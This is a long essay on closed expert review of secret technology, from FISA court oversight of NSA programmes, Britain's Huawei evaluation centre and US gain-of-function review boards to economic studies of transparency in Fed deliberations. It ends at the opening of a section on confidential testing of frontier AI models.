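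In 2006 the court began letting NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only for numbers with a reasonable suspected link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. Walton wrote in March that the court had relied on a "flawed depiction" of the programme, and that its privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". NSA explained that nobody there had fully understood the whole system. Walton made the agency ask the court's permission for individual searches until it had fixed the problems.

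The second opinion concerned Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. In May 2011 officials told the court that NSA was sometimes collecting whole bundles of internet messages when only one of them concerned a target. Judge John Bates made NSA examine a sample of about 50,000 transactions, and estimated from the results that the agency could be collecting up to 56,000 purely American communications a year. In October he ruled that NSA's handling of the bundles violated the Constitution. He complained that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme.

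Both judges acted firmly once they knew the facts, and NSA changed its procedures each time. But the court had been approving the phone records programme for almost three years before it learned how NSA really used the records. The only people in the courtroom with a reason to look for problems were the government's lawyers, who were also asking for approval.

### The outside advisers

The public learned about the phone records programme in June 2013 from Snowden's leaks. The programme's legal basis was also a surprise. The law allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court had secretly accepted that this could cover records of nearly everyone's calls. Its judges did not write a full opinion explaining why until August 2013, seven years after they first approved the programme.

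In May 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. A lower court had also heard both sides but upheld the programme, so hearing both sides did not guarantee that outcome. It did force the government to defend its reading of the law against a prepared opponent.

Congress ended bulk collection the next month and required the secret court's judges to appoint a cleared outside adviser in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless they explained why this was not appropriate. Officials also had to review the court's important opinions for publication and release as much of them as they could.

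The advisers have made some difference. In 2015 one of them argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were too loose, but the court rejected the argument. In 2018, with outside advisers again taking part, Judge James Boasberg found the rules inadequate, partly because the FBI did not properly record its searches for information about Americans. An appeals panel agreed in 2019, and both decisions became public that October.

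Advisers are much less useful when the problem is a false statement in a routine application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. An outside lawyer who saw only the applications would probably have missed most of the errors, because the contrary evidence was in the FBI's files. The inspector general found them because he could read those files and interview the agents.

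In April 2024 Congress made outside advisers the default in the court's yearly review of Section 702, but limited them to issues the court identifies. This makes it harder for them to raise a problem the judges have not noticed. These rules still applied at the start of 2026, and the court still heard most individual applications from the government alone. Section 702 was due to lapse in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, but the 1978 law that created the court has no expiry date.

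### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain tried a different arrangement for Huawei, a Chinese company that had supplied equipment for British telephone networks since 2005. Officials worried that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy on or disrupt the networks. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford. Engineers there with British security clearances could examine Huawei's source code, which the company did not want its competitors to see.

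Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that this came close to letting the company police itself. The government kept the arrangement but created an Oversight Board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was the deputy. The other members included government officials and people from British telecoms companies. The board reported every year to the prime minister's national security adviser, and the government published the reports.

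The first three reports, from 2015 to 2017, found that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In July 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this. One reason was that the engineers could not show that the code they had studied was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer translates it into the instructions the equipment runs. When the engineers translated Huawei's source code, they could not reliably get the same instructions as Huawei. Even a careful review of the source code might therefore have missed something in the product.

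The 2019 report was harsher and gave examples. The software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Some were old versions with known flaws. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in another. The board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems from the year before. But British security officials blamed the defects on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state.

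The government considered these verdicts but did not treat them as decisive. In January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. That July it ordered companies to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. The main reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips that the centre might not be able to check. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion to improve its engineering, but the board still offered only limited assurance in October 2020.

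### Why the board could publish bad news

Because the board had to report every year, telecoms companies and members of Parliament would have noticed if it had skipped a report or dropped its usual assurance without explanation. The board could also describe bad engineering without printing the code, which let it inform the public while protecting Huawei's secrets.

The centre also had enough expertise to disagree with the company. Its engineers could compile Huawei's code and report that the results did not match, whereas NIST had to ask NSA to explain elliptic curves. Huawei could not easily end the arrangement, because it needed the government's permission to keep selling equipment in Britain.

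A critical report on Huawei may have been easier to publish in 2018 because the United States was pressing its allies to exclude the company. Political convenience makes it harder to explain the three favourable reports before it, or the board's refusal to blame the Chinese government. The technical examples also gave outside engineers specific claims to dispute.

Incentives probably mattered most. GCHQ was responsible for protecting British networks and had not built the equipment, so a bad report embarrassed Huawei rather than GCHQ. NSA would have had to expose its own operation to tell the truth about Dual_EC. GCHQ also collects intelligence and can have reasons to keep a software flaw secret, so it has a conflict of interest much like NSA's. The board's reports are good evidence that a secret reviewer can publicly criticise a foreign supplier, but they don't show whether the board would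 have criticised GCHQ in the same way.

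## 2004 to 2026: Closed review of dangerous virus research

Reviewers of dangerous biology have a harder job than Huawei's reviewers did, because the details that let other scientists check an experiment can also let someone repeat it to cause harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the official definition of what biologists call dual-use research, which covers work with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. For example, a study of how a virus spreads might help doctors prepare for a pandemic but also help a terrorist start one. Unlike the Soviet and South African germ weapons scientists, academic virologists intend to publish such work.

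In 2002 a committee of the US National Academies, led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking for ways to reduce this danger without holding back research. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, a group of outside experts that included microbiologists, public health specialists and a retired judge. The board advises the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

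NSABB comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its existence and membership are public. Most of its early meetings were open. Its list of past meetings records a closed session in September 2005 to review confidential information and another in January 2007 for a security briefing.

### The H5N1 papers

In the autumn of 2011 the board reviewed two papers about H5N1, a strain of bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made the virus spread between mammals. They had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

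NIH had paid for both projects after an expert panel called for research on whether bird flu could evolve to spread between people. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, said it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, thought those concerns should have come up, because the experiments did at least two of the things that Fink's committee had warned about. The board saw the work after the experiments were finished, so it could advise only on what to publish.

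In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let someone copy the experiments. This would warn health officials that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat without giving would-be attackers instructions. The journals were willing to do this if someone could find a way to share the full papers with scientists who needed them (CIDRAP News, *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*), but nobody found one in time.

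The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting about the papers in February 2012, where the authors presented unpublished data and explained their results more fully. They clarified, for example, that Fouchier's virus had not been highly lethal when it spread through the air, according to slides by Patterson (2012), the NIH official responsible for the board. The authors then revised their papers, and the health department asked the board to review the new versions.

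### The reversed votes

The board met in closed session on March 29 and 30. Its members read the revised papers and questioned the authors. They also heard from flu experts, journal editors and health officials, saw unpublished information about the spread of the virus in nature, and received a classified security briefing.

They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific corrections.

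NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also thought the results might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to withhold some.

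The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it. The altered virus seemed to them as dangerous as the original. They doubted that the health benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a new strain quickly enough and the virus might evolve differently in nature. The two sides disagreed about a basic scientific fact after reading the same paper and hearing the same experts.

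### Osterholm's complaint

One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained about the meeting in a letter to Amy Patterson that leaked on April 13. He wrote that NIH officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. He thought they mainly wanted to get the government out of an awkward position. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by Osterholm's own research centre, summarises his main objections:

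- The experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
- Nobody who worked on controlling H5N1 outbreaks in the field spoke about whether the data would really help.
- The classified briefing was one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. It did not cover the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

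Osterholm also revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a result that was not in the paper. Osterholm expected the board to face the same problem with the next manuscript. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge on the board, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said that Osterholm's points were valid and deserved serious discussion.

Patterson wrote back on April 25 that NIH had sent members the draft agenda on March 21, but could find no comments from Osterholm and had received no suggestions from him for other speakers. Officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented the people who monitor and control the virus. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she could not discuss the content of the security briefing but said that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

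Her point about the agenda is good, because Osterholm had a chance to object before the meeting. She was less convincing about the experts' conflict of interest. She replied that the board's own members were impartial experts, but the board had invited outsiders because its members needed specialist help. NIH also had a conflict, since it had funded both projects and then organised their review. This need not have biased anyone, but it was a good reason to let someone else choose the speakers.

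### What outsiders could conclude

Between December and March, the researchers revised their papers, new evidence emerged about the virus in nature, and the board heard the classified briefing. Outsiders could judge the papers once *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's report mentioned the new evidence but gave no details, and the briefing stayed secret.

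The briefing clearly influenced some members. Keim told a Senate committee that many of them came away thinking that publishing the full papers would not increase the risk, according to CIDRAP News' *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate*. But the briefing cannot explain every vote. Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper although he thought the briefing was useless, and six people who heard it still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The vote on Fouchier's paper was fairly close, though. If the briefing changed four members' minds, they would have voted 10 to 8 against publication without it.

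Intelligence agencies may well know whether a particular terrorist group is looking for a new virus, but they have no special knowledge of how careful university laboratories will be, and they can't say who will read the paper in ten years. An unclassified summary could have listed the kinds of threat the briefing covered without revealing sources. Outsiders could then have checked Osterholm's complaint that the briefing left out an important one.

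There was also a more practical argument for publication. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the work, pointed out that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). Nuclear weapons designs are secret from the start, but the flu results had already passed through universities, journals and conferences in several countries. By March the board's original plan was probably unworkable, so recommending publication was reasonable even if the briefing was poor. This does not show that publication was safe, and neither would years without an attack, because an attack was unlikely in any given year.

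### The enhanced-pathogen committee

Both sides on the board agreed that someone should review risky experiments before they began. The number of projects seemed manageable. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate hearing in April 2012 that 10 of the 381 outside projects in a recent NIH inventory raised dual-use concerns, and that seven of those involved influenza.

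In October 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review committee for enhanced pathogens, known as the P3CO Review Group after the policy guidance on "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight". NIH had to refer a project to the committee before funding it. The committee's membership was not public, although its existence was. According to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, only people involved in the process, the NSABB and a few members of Congress knew who the reviewers were.

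The committee reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The first two, which NIH referred in 2018, were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The committee accepted them with changes to reduce the risk, and concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. It rejected the risky parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, and NIH did not fund them.

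The government did not announce the two approvals. *Science* revealed them and reported that they were for the same laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands that had started the controversy in 2011. After critics protested in the *Washington Post*, officials named the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Other virologists therefore could not check the committee's conclusion that there was no safer way to do the research. Outside scientists are good at testing this kind of claim, and officials could have removed any dangerous details before releasing the reviews.

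The committee rejected two of the four projects it reviewed, which suggests that it did not approve projects automatically. The more serious complaint was that it saw so few. Robert Kadlec, who ran the preparedness office at the time, said of NIH that "they were grading their own homework". *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022), from the conservative magazine The Federalist, reports that the *Washington Post* had found at least 18 projects between 2012 and 2020 that appeared to be gain-of-function research, eight of them approved after 2017. Republicans in Congress complained that NIH had referred only one proposal that began after 2017. These figures are not fully comparable, because the newspaper's definition of gain-of-function research may have been broader than the official rule.

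In a story republished by Village News (2021), Ebright went further and accused NIH leaders of having "systematically nullified" the review by not referring projects. His examples included a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation. NIH replied that Fauci's institute had reviewed the grant carefully and decided that it was not gain-of-function research. The institute may have been right, but it was judging its own grant, and the committee never saw the project, so it could not disagree. In this respect the committee was in a weaker position than the AEC's reactor advisers, who had to review every power reactor after 1957.

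Anonymity has a reasonable defence. Virus research attracts angry public arguments, and people who approve or reject a project could face threats, or pressure from applicants, who in a small field may be colleagues or may later review the reviewers' own work. But these risks mainly justify hiding how each person voted. NIH publishes the names of the scientists on its ordinary grant panels without saying who reviewed which application, and the health department could have done the same. Because it kept the whole list secret, outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest or notice gaps in the committee's expertise. Before leaving as NIH director in December 2021, Francis Collins said he was open to naming the members. The committee's chair wanted more openness, and the NSABB later recommended more transparency.

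GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the health department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. Officials told other parts of the government how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how they had dealt with the risks, but did not report this more widely.

### The order of May 2025 and the new review body

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave it an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that he was disappointed by how little detail the public would get about risky projects.

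That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy within 120 days, by early September. Two days after the signing, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for a public source of information about the affected projects, including, where the law allowed, those that officials had stopped.

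The U.S. Government's new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months late. It permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only might be dangerous, an "independent third-party review body" has to review it first. This body is still advisory, because it makes recommendations to the funding agency, which decides.

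The policy deals with several of the complaints about the old committee. The new body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations every year. It may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the cases in which researchers declared their work not dangerous. This could catch projects that nobody referred, which the old committee had no way to do. But 25 per cent is a maximum, so the body could audit almost none and still follow the policy.

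The yearly report can leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety of the research, business secrets or sensitive personal information. These exceptions are sensible, but together they could cover most of a risk review. The policy is also less open than the order about risky research done without federal money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report such research to their main funding agency, which passes the information to White House officials and may treat it as a business secret.

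Scientists have complained more about the wording. The ban depends on whether research could have "significant negative societal consequences", which experts could easily disagree about. Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Because the rule is so vague, the body will set much of the policy through its decisions, and researchers will need to see its reasons as well as its totals.

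Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the new body. In early December, ASPR's page listed no members, and no reviews for the year. ASPR said there that it would give more details "at a later date" and that a federally funded research centre would run the body to keep it independent. That would separate the reviewers somewhat from NIH. It might also weaken the public's right to attend meetings, if agencies treat the body as outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as they do Jason. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place.

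## 1993 to 2026: Theories and tests of closed deliberation

Officials have long defended closed reviews by claiming that the public would accept the secrecy if it understood the reasons, and that advisers speak more frankly in private. Since the 1990s, political theorists and lawyers have examined the first claim. Economists have tested the second, mostly with records from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

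### Public rules for secret decisions

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens cannot judge a policy they know nothing about, but that some policies they might well want would stop working if everyone knew the details. He proposed "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the government may keep a particular fact secret if the public can debate the decision to keep that kind of fact secret. For example, a legislature can openly debate whether the police may use unmarked cars and still keep the cars' number plates secret.

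In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska gives a reason why such secrets could bind people. Citizens of a democracy accept many laws they haven't read, and even some they think are mistaken, because they have authorised the legislature to decide. If their acceptance does not depend on the content of each decision, it can also cover decisions whose content they are not allowed to see. It covers these only within limits that citizens have set, and only if someone checks that officials stay within them. It also covers only shallow secrets, because nobody can respect a restriction they have never heard of.

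The problem with Thompson's proposal is that a broad public rule can cover secrets that nobody expected. Pozen gives the example of American radiation experiments on people. Everyone knew that a country at war would have military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that they included these experiments. The phone records programme had the same problem, because the court's interpretation of the public law was secret. Thompson also conceded that some policies would fail if the government disclosed even their general outline, so his test must either forbid them or make an exception.

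Officials usually justify such exceptions as necessary, but Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that this justification has no natural limit. The British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, using a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner pointed out that the most significant Cabinet minutes would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot authorise secrecy in advance. At most, people can decide in hindsight that they have no reason to regret it. They can do this only if they eventually learn what happened, so a firm date for disclosure is much more important than it looks.

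### The case against deep secrets

Pozen thinks governments can justify many shallow secrets but very few deep ones. Advisers may well speak more freely if nobody will publish their words, but that is no reason to hide that they are meeting. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and their discussions don't seem to suffer.

Deep secrecy also hurts the people who keep the secret. Outsiders with useful information do not offer it, because they don't know anyone needs it. Insiders who object have few people to complain to, so they may go straight to the press. Pozen gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme.

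His remedy is to tell as many kinds of people as possible. If officials cannot inform the public, they should inform Congress or, failing that, at least another agency. He accepts that deep secrecy sometimes helps, for instance when health officials need a few days to study a new virus without causing panic. Such secrecy is easier to defend when officials have clear authority, face a crisis, have a narrow aim and admit what they did soon afterwards.

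But making a secret shallow may not achieve much. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that critics have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. The surveillance court's existence was public, for example, but outsiders could not find out that NSA was breaking its rules. Pozen also admits that his view is very hard to test, because researchers can study only the deep secrets that have come out. His argument is a good reason to disclose that a review body exists, but people also need someone who can find out what it is doing.

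### Who oversees the overseers?

The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that any overseer can reliably check officials who work in secret. Judges and members of Congress often lack the relevant information and find it hard to tell how much harm a disclosure would cause, so they tend to defer to those officials. If overseers get full access in secret, the public has to trust them without seeing their evidence. *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner* explains that the founders of the United States gave foreign affairs to the president partly because they expected a large, divided Congress to leak, which suggests that they never intended Congress to oversee everything.

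In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar therefore argues that democracies have to rely partly on unauthorised leaks. According to Noden (2016), in *Politics*, Sagar would justify a leak only if it revealed an abuse of public authority, rested on clear and convincing evidence, and did not threaten public safety out of proportion to the abuse. Ideally the leaker would also come forward, so that others could judge their motives. But people who do so risk their careers and sometimes prison, so many leaks are anonymous.

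He is probably too pessimistic about overseers. The inspector general in the Carter Page case and the engineers who checked Huawei's code both found serious problems. They had direct access to the evidence and the skill to examine it, while the surveillance court mostly had to rely on what the government told it.

Leaks can expose wrongdoing that an insider has noticed, but not a mistake that every insider has missed, and Sagar's conditions do not address this further weakness. No leak could have warned the public about the weak theory behind the first hydrogen bomb design while the people working on it still believed the figures.

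### Secrecy as regulation

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, known as the Moynihan Commission, treated secrecy as a problem of bureaucracy. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one in which "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". According to FAS, the commission's chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, explained the idea to Congress in May 1997 by citing the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber had argued that officials guard what they know because it gives them power over everyone else.

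On this view, officials can create excessive secrecy without bad motives. An official who classifies a document avoids blame for a leak, while other people bear the consequences of not knowing what it contains. Governments usually restrain regulators by making them publish their rules, hear objections and justify the costs. The commission's members from Congress introduced a bill to put the classification system into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes the bill as having support from both parties and in both houses, but Congress never passed it.

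A law might have changed less than the commission hoped. Companies fight ordinary regulations because they know which rules cost them money, but people harmed by a secret often do not know they have anything to fight. Congress had already legislated on one kind of secret, nuclear weapons data, and had produced the broadest secrecy rule of all, "born secret." A law could usefully set time limits and make officials report how much they classify, but officials would still decide in private whether each document met the standard.

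### Why watching an expert can backfire

These arguments leave open whether closed meetings produce better advice. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat modeled an expert who wants to seem capable, and distinguished between seeing what the expert does and seeing the results.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that one programme in five has a serious flaw, and that half of all experts are able and half are weak. Able experts always know whether there is a flaw. Weak experts are right 60 per cent of the time. If everyone reports honestly, able experts report a flaw in 20 per cent of programmes, while weak experts report one in:

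(0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.44, or 44 per cent

Now suppose that an employer sees the reports but never learns whether the flaws are real. The chance that an expert is able is then:

after reporting a flaw: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.44) ≈ 31 per cent

after reporting no flaw: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.56) ≈ 59 per cent

Even an able expert who has found a real flaw will look worse for reporting it. Experts who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to ignore what they know and say what an able expert would usually say. Prat calls this conformism. It makes the advice worse and makes it harder for the employer to tell which experts are good.

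The incentive changes if the employer later finds out whether the flaw was real. Only weak experts miss real flaws, so an expert who stayed silent about one is certainly weak. An expert who reported it has a better than even chance of being able:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.6) ≈ 63 per cent

Speaking up is now worthwhile. Prat also found that the two kinds of transparency complement each other, so an employer gains more from watching an expert's actions if it can also see the results.

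*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that letting an employer see the results of an expert's advice can still do harm. In the example, when a weak expert sees signs of a flaw, the flaw is real only 27 per cent of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.44). An expert who wants to be proved right will therefore say that there is none. But if the programme is a nuclear reactor, the employer needs to know about a 27 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Reviewers of dangerous technology should therefore report how likely a problem is, because rewarding them only for a correct yes or no discourages useful warnings.

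### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

A discovery at the Federal Reserve gave economists an unusual chance to test these ideas. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee, made up of seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents, sets US interest rates. Staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In the autumn of 1993, members learned that staff had kept transcripts going back to the 1970s. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release new ones after five years.

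The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Until the discovery, members had spoken as if nobody outside would ever read their words. They then knew that historians and journalists would. Members had not chosen when this changed, so researchers could compare the two periods.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record when members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. This was better than counting formal votes against him, because members often objected in discussion and then voted with him. They found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew the transcripts would become public.

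Such a comparison cannot rule out other causes. Greenspan's reputation was growing in the 1990s, and members may have disagreed less because they had more confidence in him. Members who expect a transcript to be published also have a reason to settle their differences in informal talks beforehand, which would reduce disagreement at the recorded meeting even if nobody had changed their mind.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have less of a reputation and more to prove, so publication should affect them more. The method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the extra effect on them as:

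(newer members after − newer members before) − (experienced members after − experienced members before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's behaviour equally, such as a calmer economy. The researchers used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

Hansen and colleagues found evidence of both effects in Prat's theory. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they were preparing more thoroughly. When it moved on to the interest rate decision, they joined in the debate less. The researchers also measured members' influence by how often others later took up the topics they had raised. Newer members became more influential on this measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open debate.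 This conclusion is reasonable, but members can take up a topic without making a better decision, and the study did not show that the committee set interest rates better.

Other evidence from the Fed is mixed. An analysis of the language in the transcripts found no change in how respectfully members treated each other after publication began. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes research that found that members persistently disagreed, largely because they had different beliefs about how many jobs would be lost by reducing inflation. The committee still usually appeared united in public, which the researchers attributed to the chair's unusual power. A dominant chair can therefore suppress dissent with or without publication.

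Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, proposed a compromise in a 2014 review for the Bank of England. The Bank's committee would debate freely in a first meeting with no published transcript, then release a transcript of its decision meeting after eight years. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, who co-wrote the study of dissent at the Fed, expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

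### A laboratory test

The economists Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes tested the same question in a laboratory, where they could control what outsiders saw. Participants formed committees and received private clues about the right decision, with more accurate clues going to more able members. They discussed the decision and voted, and each had a reason to appear able. Outsiders saw only the final decision in some committees, the decision and each member's vote in others, and the discussion as well in the most open ones.

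Openness made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting, and sharply changed how often they made mistakes. Participants in the open committees shared more information than the theory had predicted, so people may be somewhat less concerned with their reputations than economists assume.

The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Fed studies, because the researchers set the level of openness themselves. But its participants had no careers at stake and could not spend weeks preparing. It therefore tested the harm from conformity much better than it tested the benefit that Hansen and colleagues found, which came largely from members preparing more for the meeting.

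### How much the Fed resembles a weapons review

The Fed's committee, like a weapons or AI review panel, is a small group of specialists who discuss uncertain evidence and care about their reputations. But the Fed publishes its decisions, and anyone can follow inflation and unemployment afterwards, even if economists argue about how much the committee affected them. A dangerous reactor or weapon design can go for decades without an accident, so its reviewers may never learn whether they were right, and they face much less discipline from visible results.

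The Fed's members also make the decision themselves, while most secret panels only advise an agency. Even when a panel meets in private, the agency may read its advice and decide whether to invite its members back. In that case, Prat's model predicts that members will conform to the agency's views. After the Oppenheimer hearing, an American weapons adviser had more to fear from officials with access to the files than from newspaper readers, and closing meetings to the public did not protect against those officials.

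The Fed studies therefore give some support for keeping individual remarks private for a time, but little evidence on whether a panel should withhold its conclusions. In 1957 Congress made the reactor safety committee publish its reports, which gave the committee's view without recording who had said what, and the committee kept stating its doubts. The Fed's five-year delay would also suit some subjects better than others. A bomb design can remain in use for decades, but an AI company may replace a model within months, so a transcript released after five years would come too late to affect how anyone used the model.

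### Five insiders or a hundred outsiders

Frank discussion is useful only if someone on the panel has noticed the problem. Another invented example compares a small cleared panel with a larger group of outsiders. Suppose that a system has one serious flaw, and that each of five cleared experts has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent

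Now suppose that the government publishes the design and a hundred outsiders look at it. They have less time and less experience, so each has only a 2 per cent chance:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

The outsiders as a group are more likely than the panel to find the flaw, although each outsider is only a tenth as likely to find it as a panel member. About 55 outsiders would match the panel.

Both sums assume that the reviewers succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely for a panel that hears the same briefing from the same agency. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the briefing hides the flaw from all five, the panel's figure falls to:

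0.7 × 67 per cent ≈ 47 per cent

Adding more experts has a limited effect. Ten would raise the figure to about 62 per cent, and no number could raise it above 70 per cent, because all of them would miss whatever the briefing hid. The SKIPJACK panel ran this kind of risk because it depended on the NSA's briefings.

Outsiders can share a blind spot too, for instance if they all learned the same mistaken theory. If that blind spot also had a 30 per cent chance of hiding the flaw, their chance of finding it would fall to about 61 per cent. They may not look at all, since nobody pays them to.

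The sums also leave out the harm disclosure can do. One of the hundred outsiders might use the flaw instead of reporting it, and a published weapon design could help an enemy even if it had no flaw. In the example, publication raises the chance of finding the flaw from 47 to 87 per cent. If finding it is worth 100 units, publication is worthwhile only if it does less than about 40 units of harm. The harm could easily be that small for a cipher that has to stay secure after an enemy learns how it works, but is very unlikely to be for a hydrogen bomb.

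The government could also get about half the benefit of publication without revealing anything new outside the panel. If the five experts could search the files and run their own tests, and this removed the risk from the briefing, their chance of finding the flaw would rise from 47 per cent back to 67 per cent.

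## 2023 to 2026: Confidential testing and reporting by AI companies

Secret panels mostly reviewed government weapons and codes, and governments could order their own staff to open the files. The most capable AI models belong to private companies, known as frontier labs, and outsiders have mostly seen only what these companies agreed to show them.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but labs often have better ones that they have not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Labs need time to test a model before release. They also use unreleased models for their own research, and a company whose model speeds up that research has little reason to sell it to competitors.

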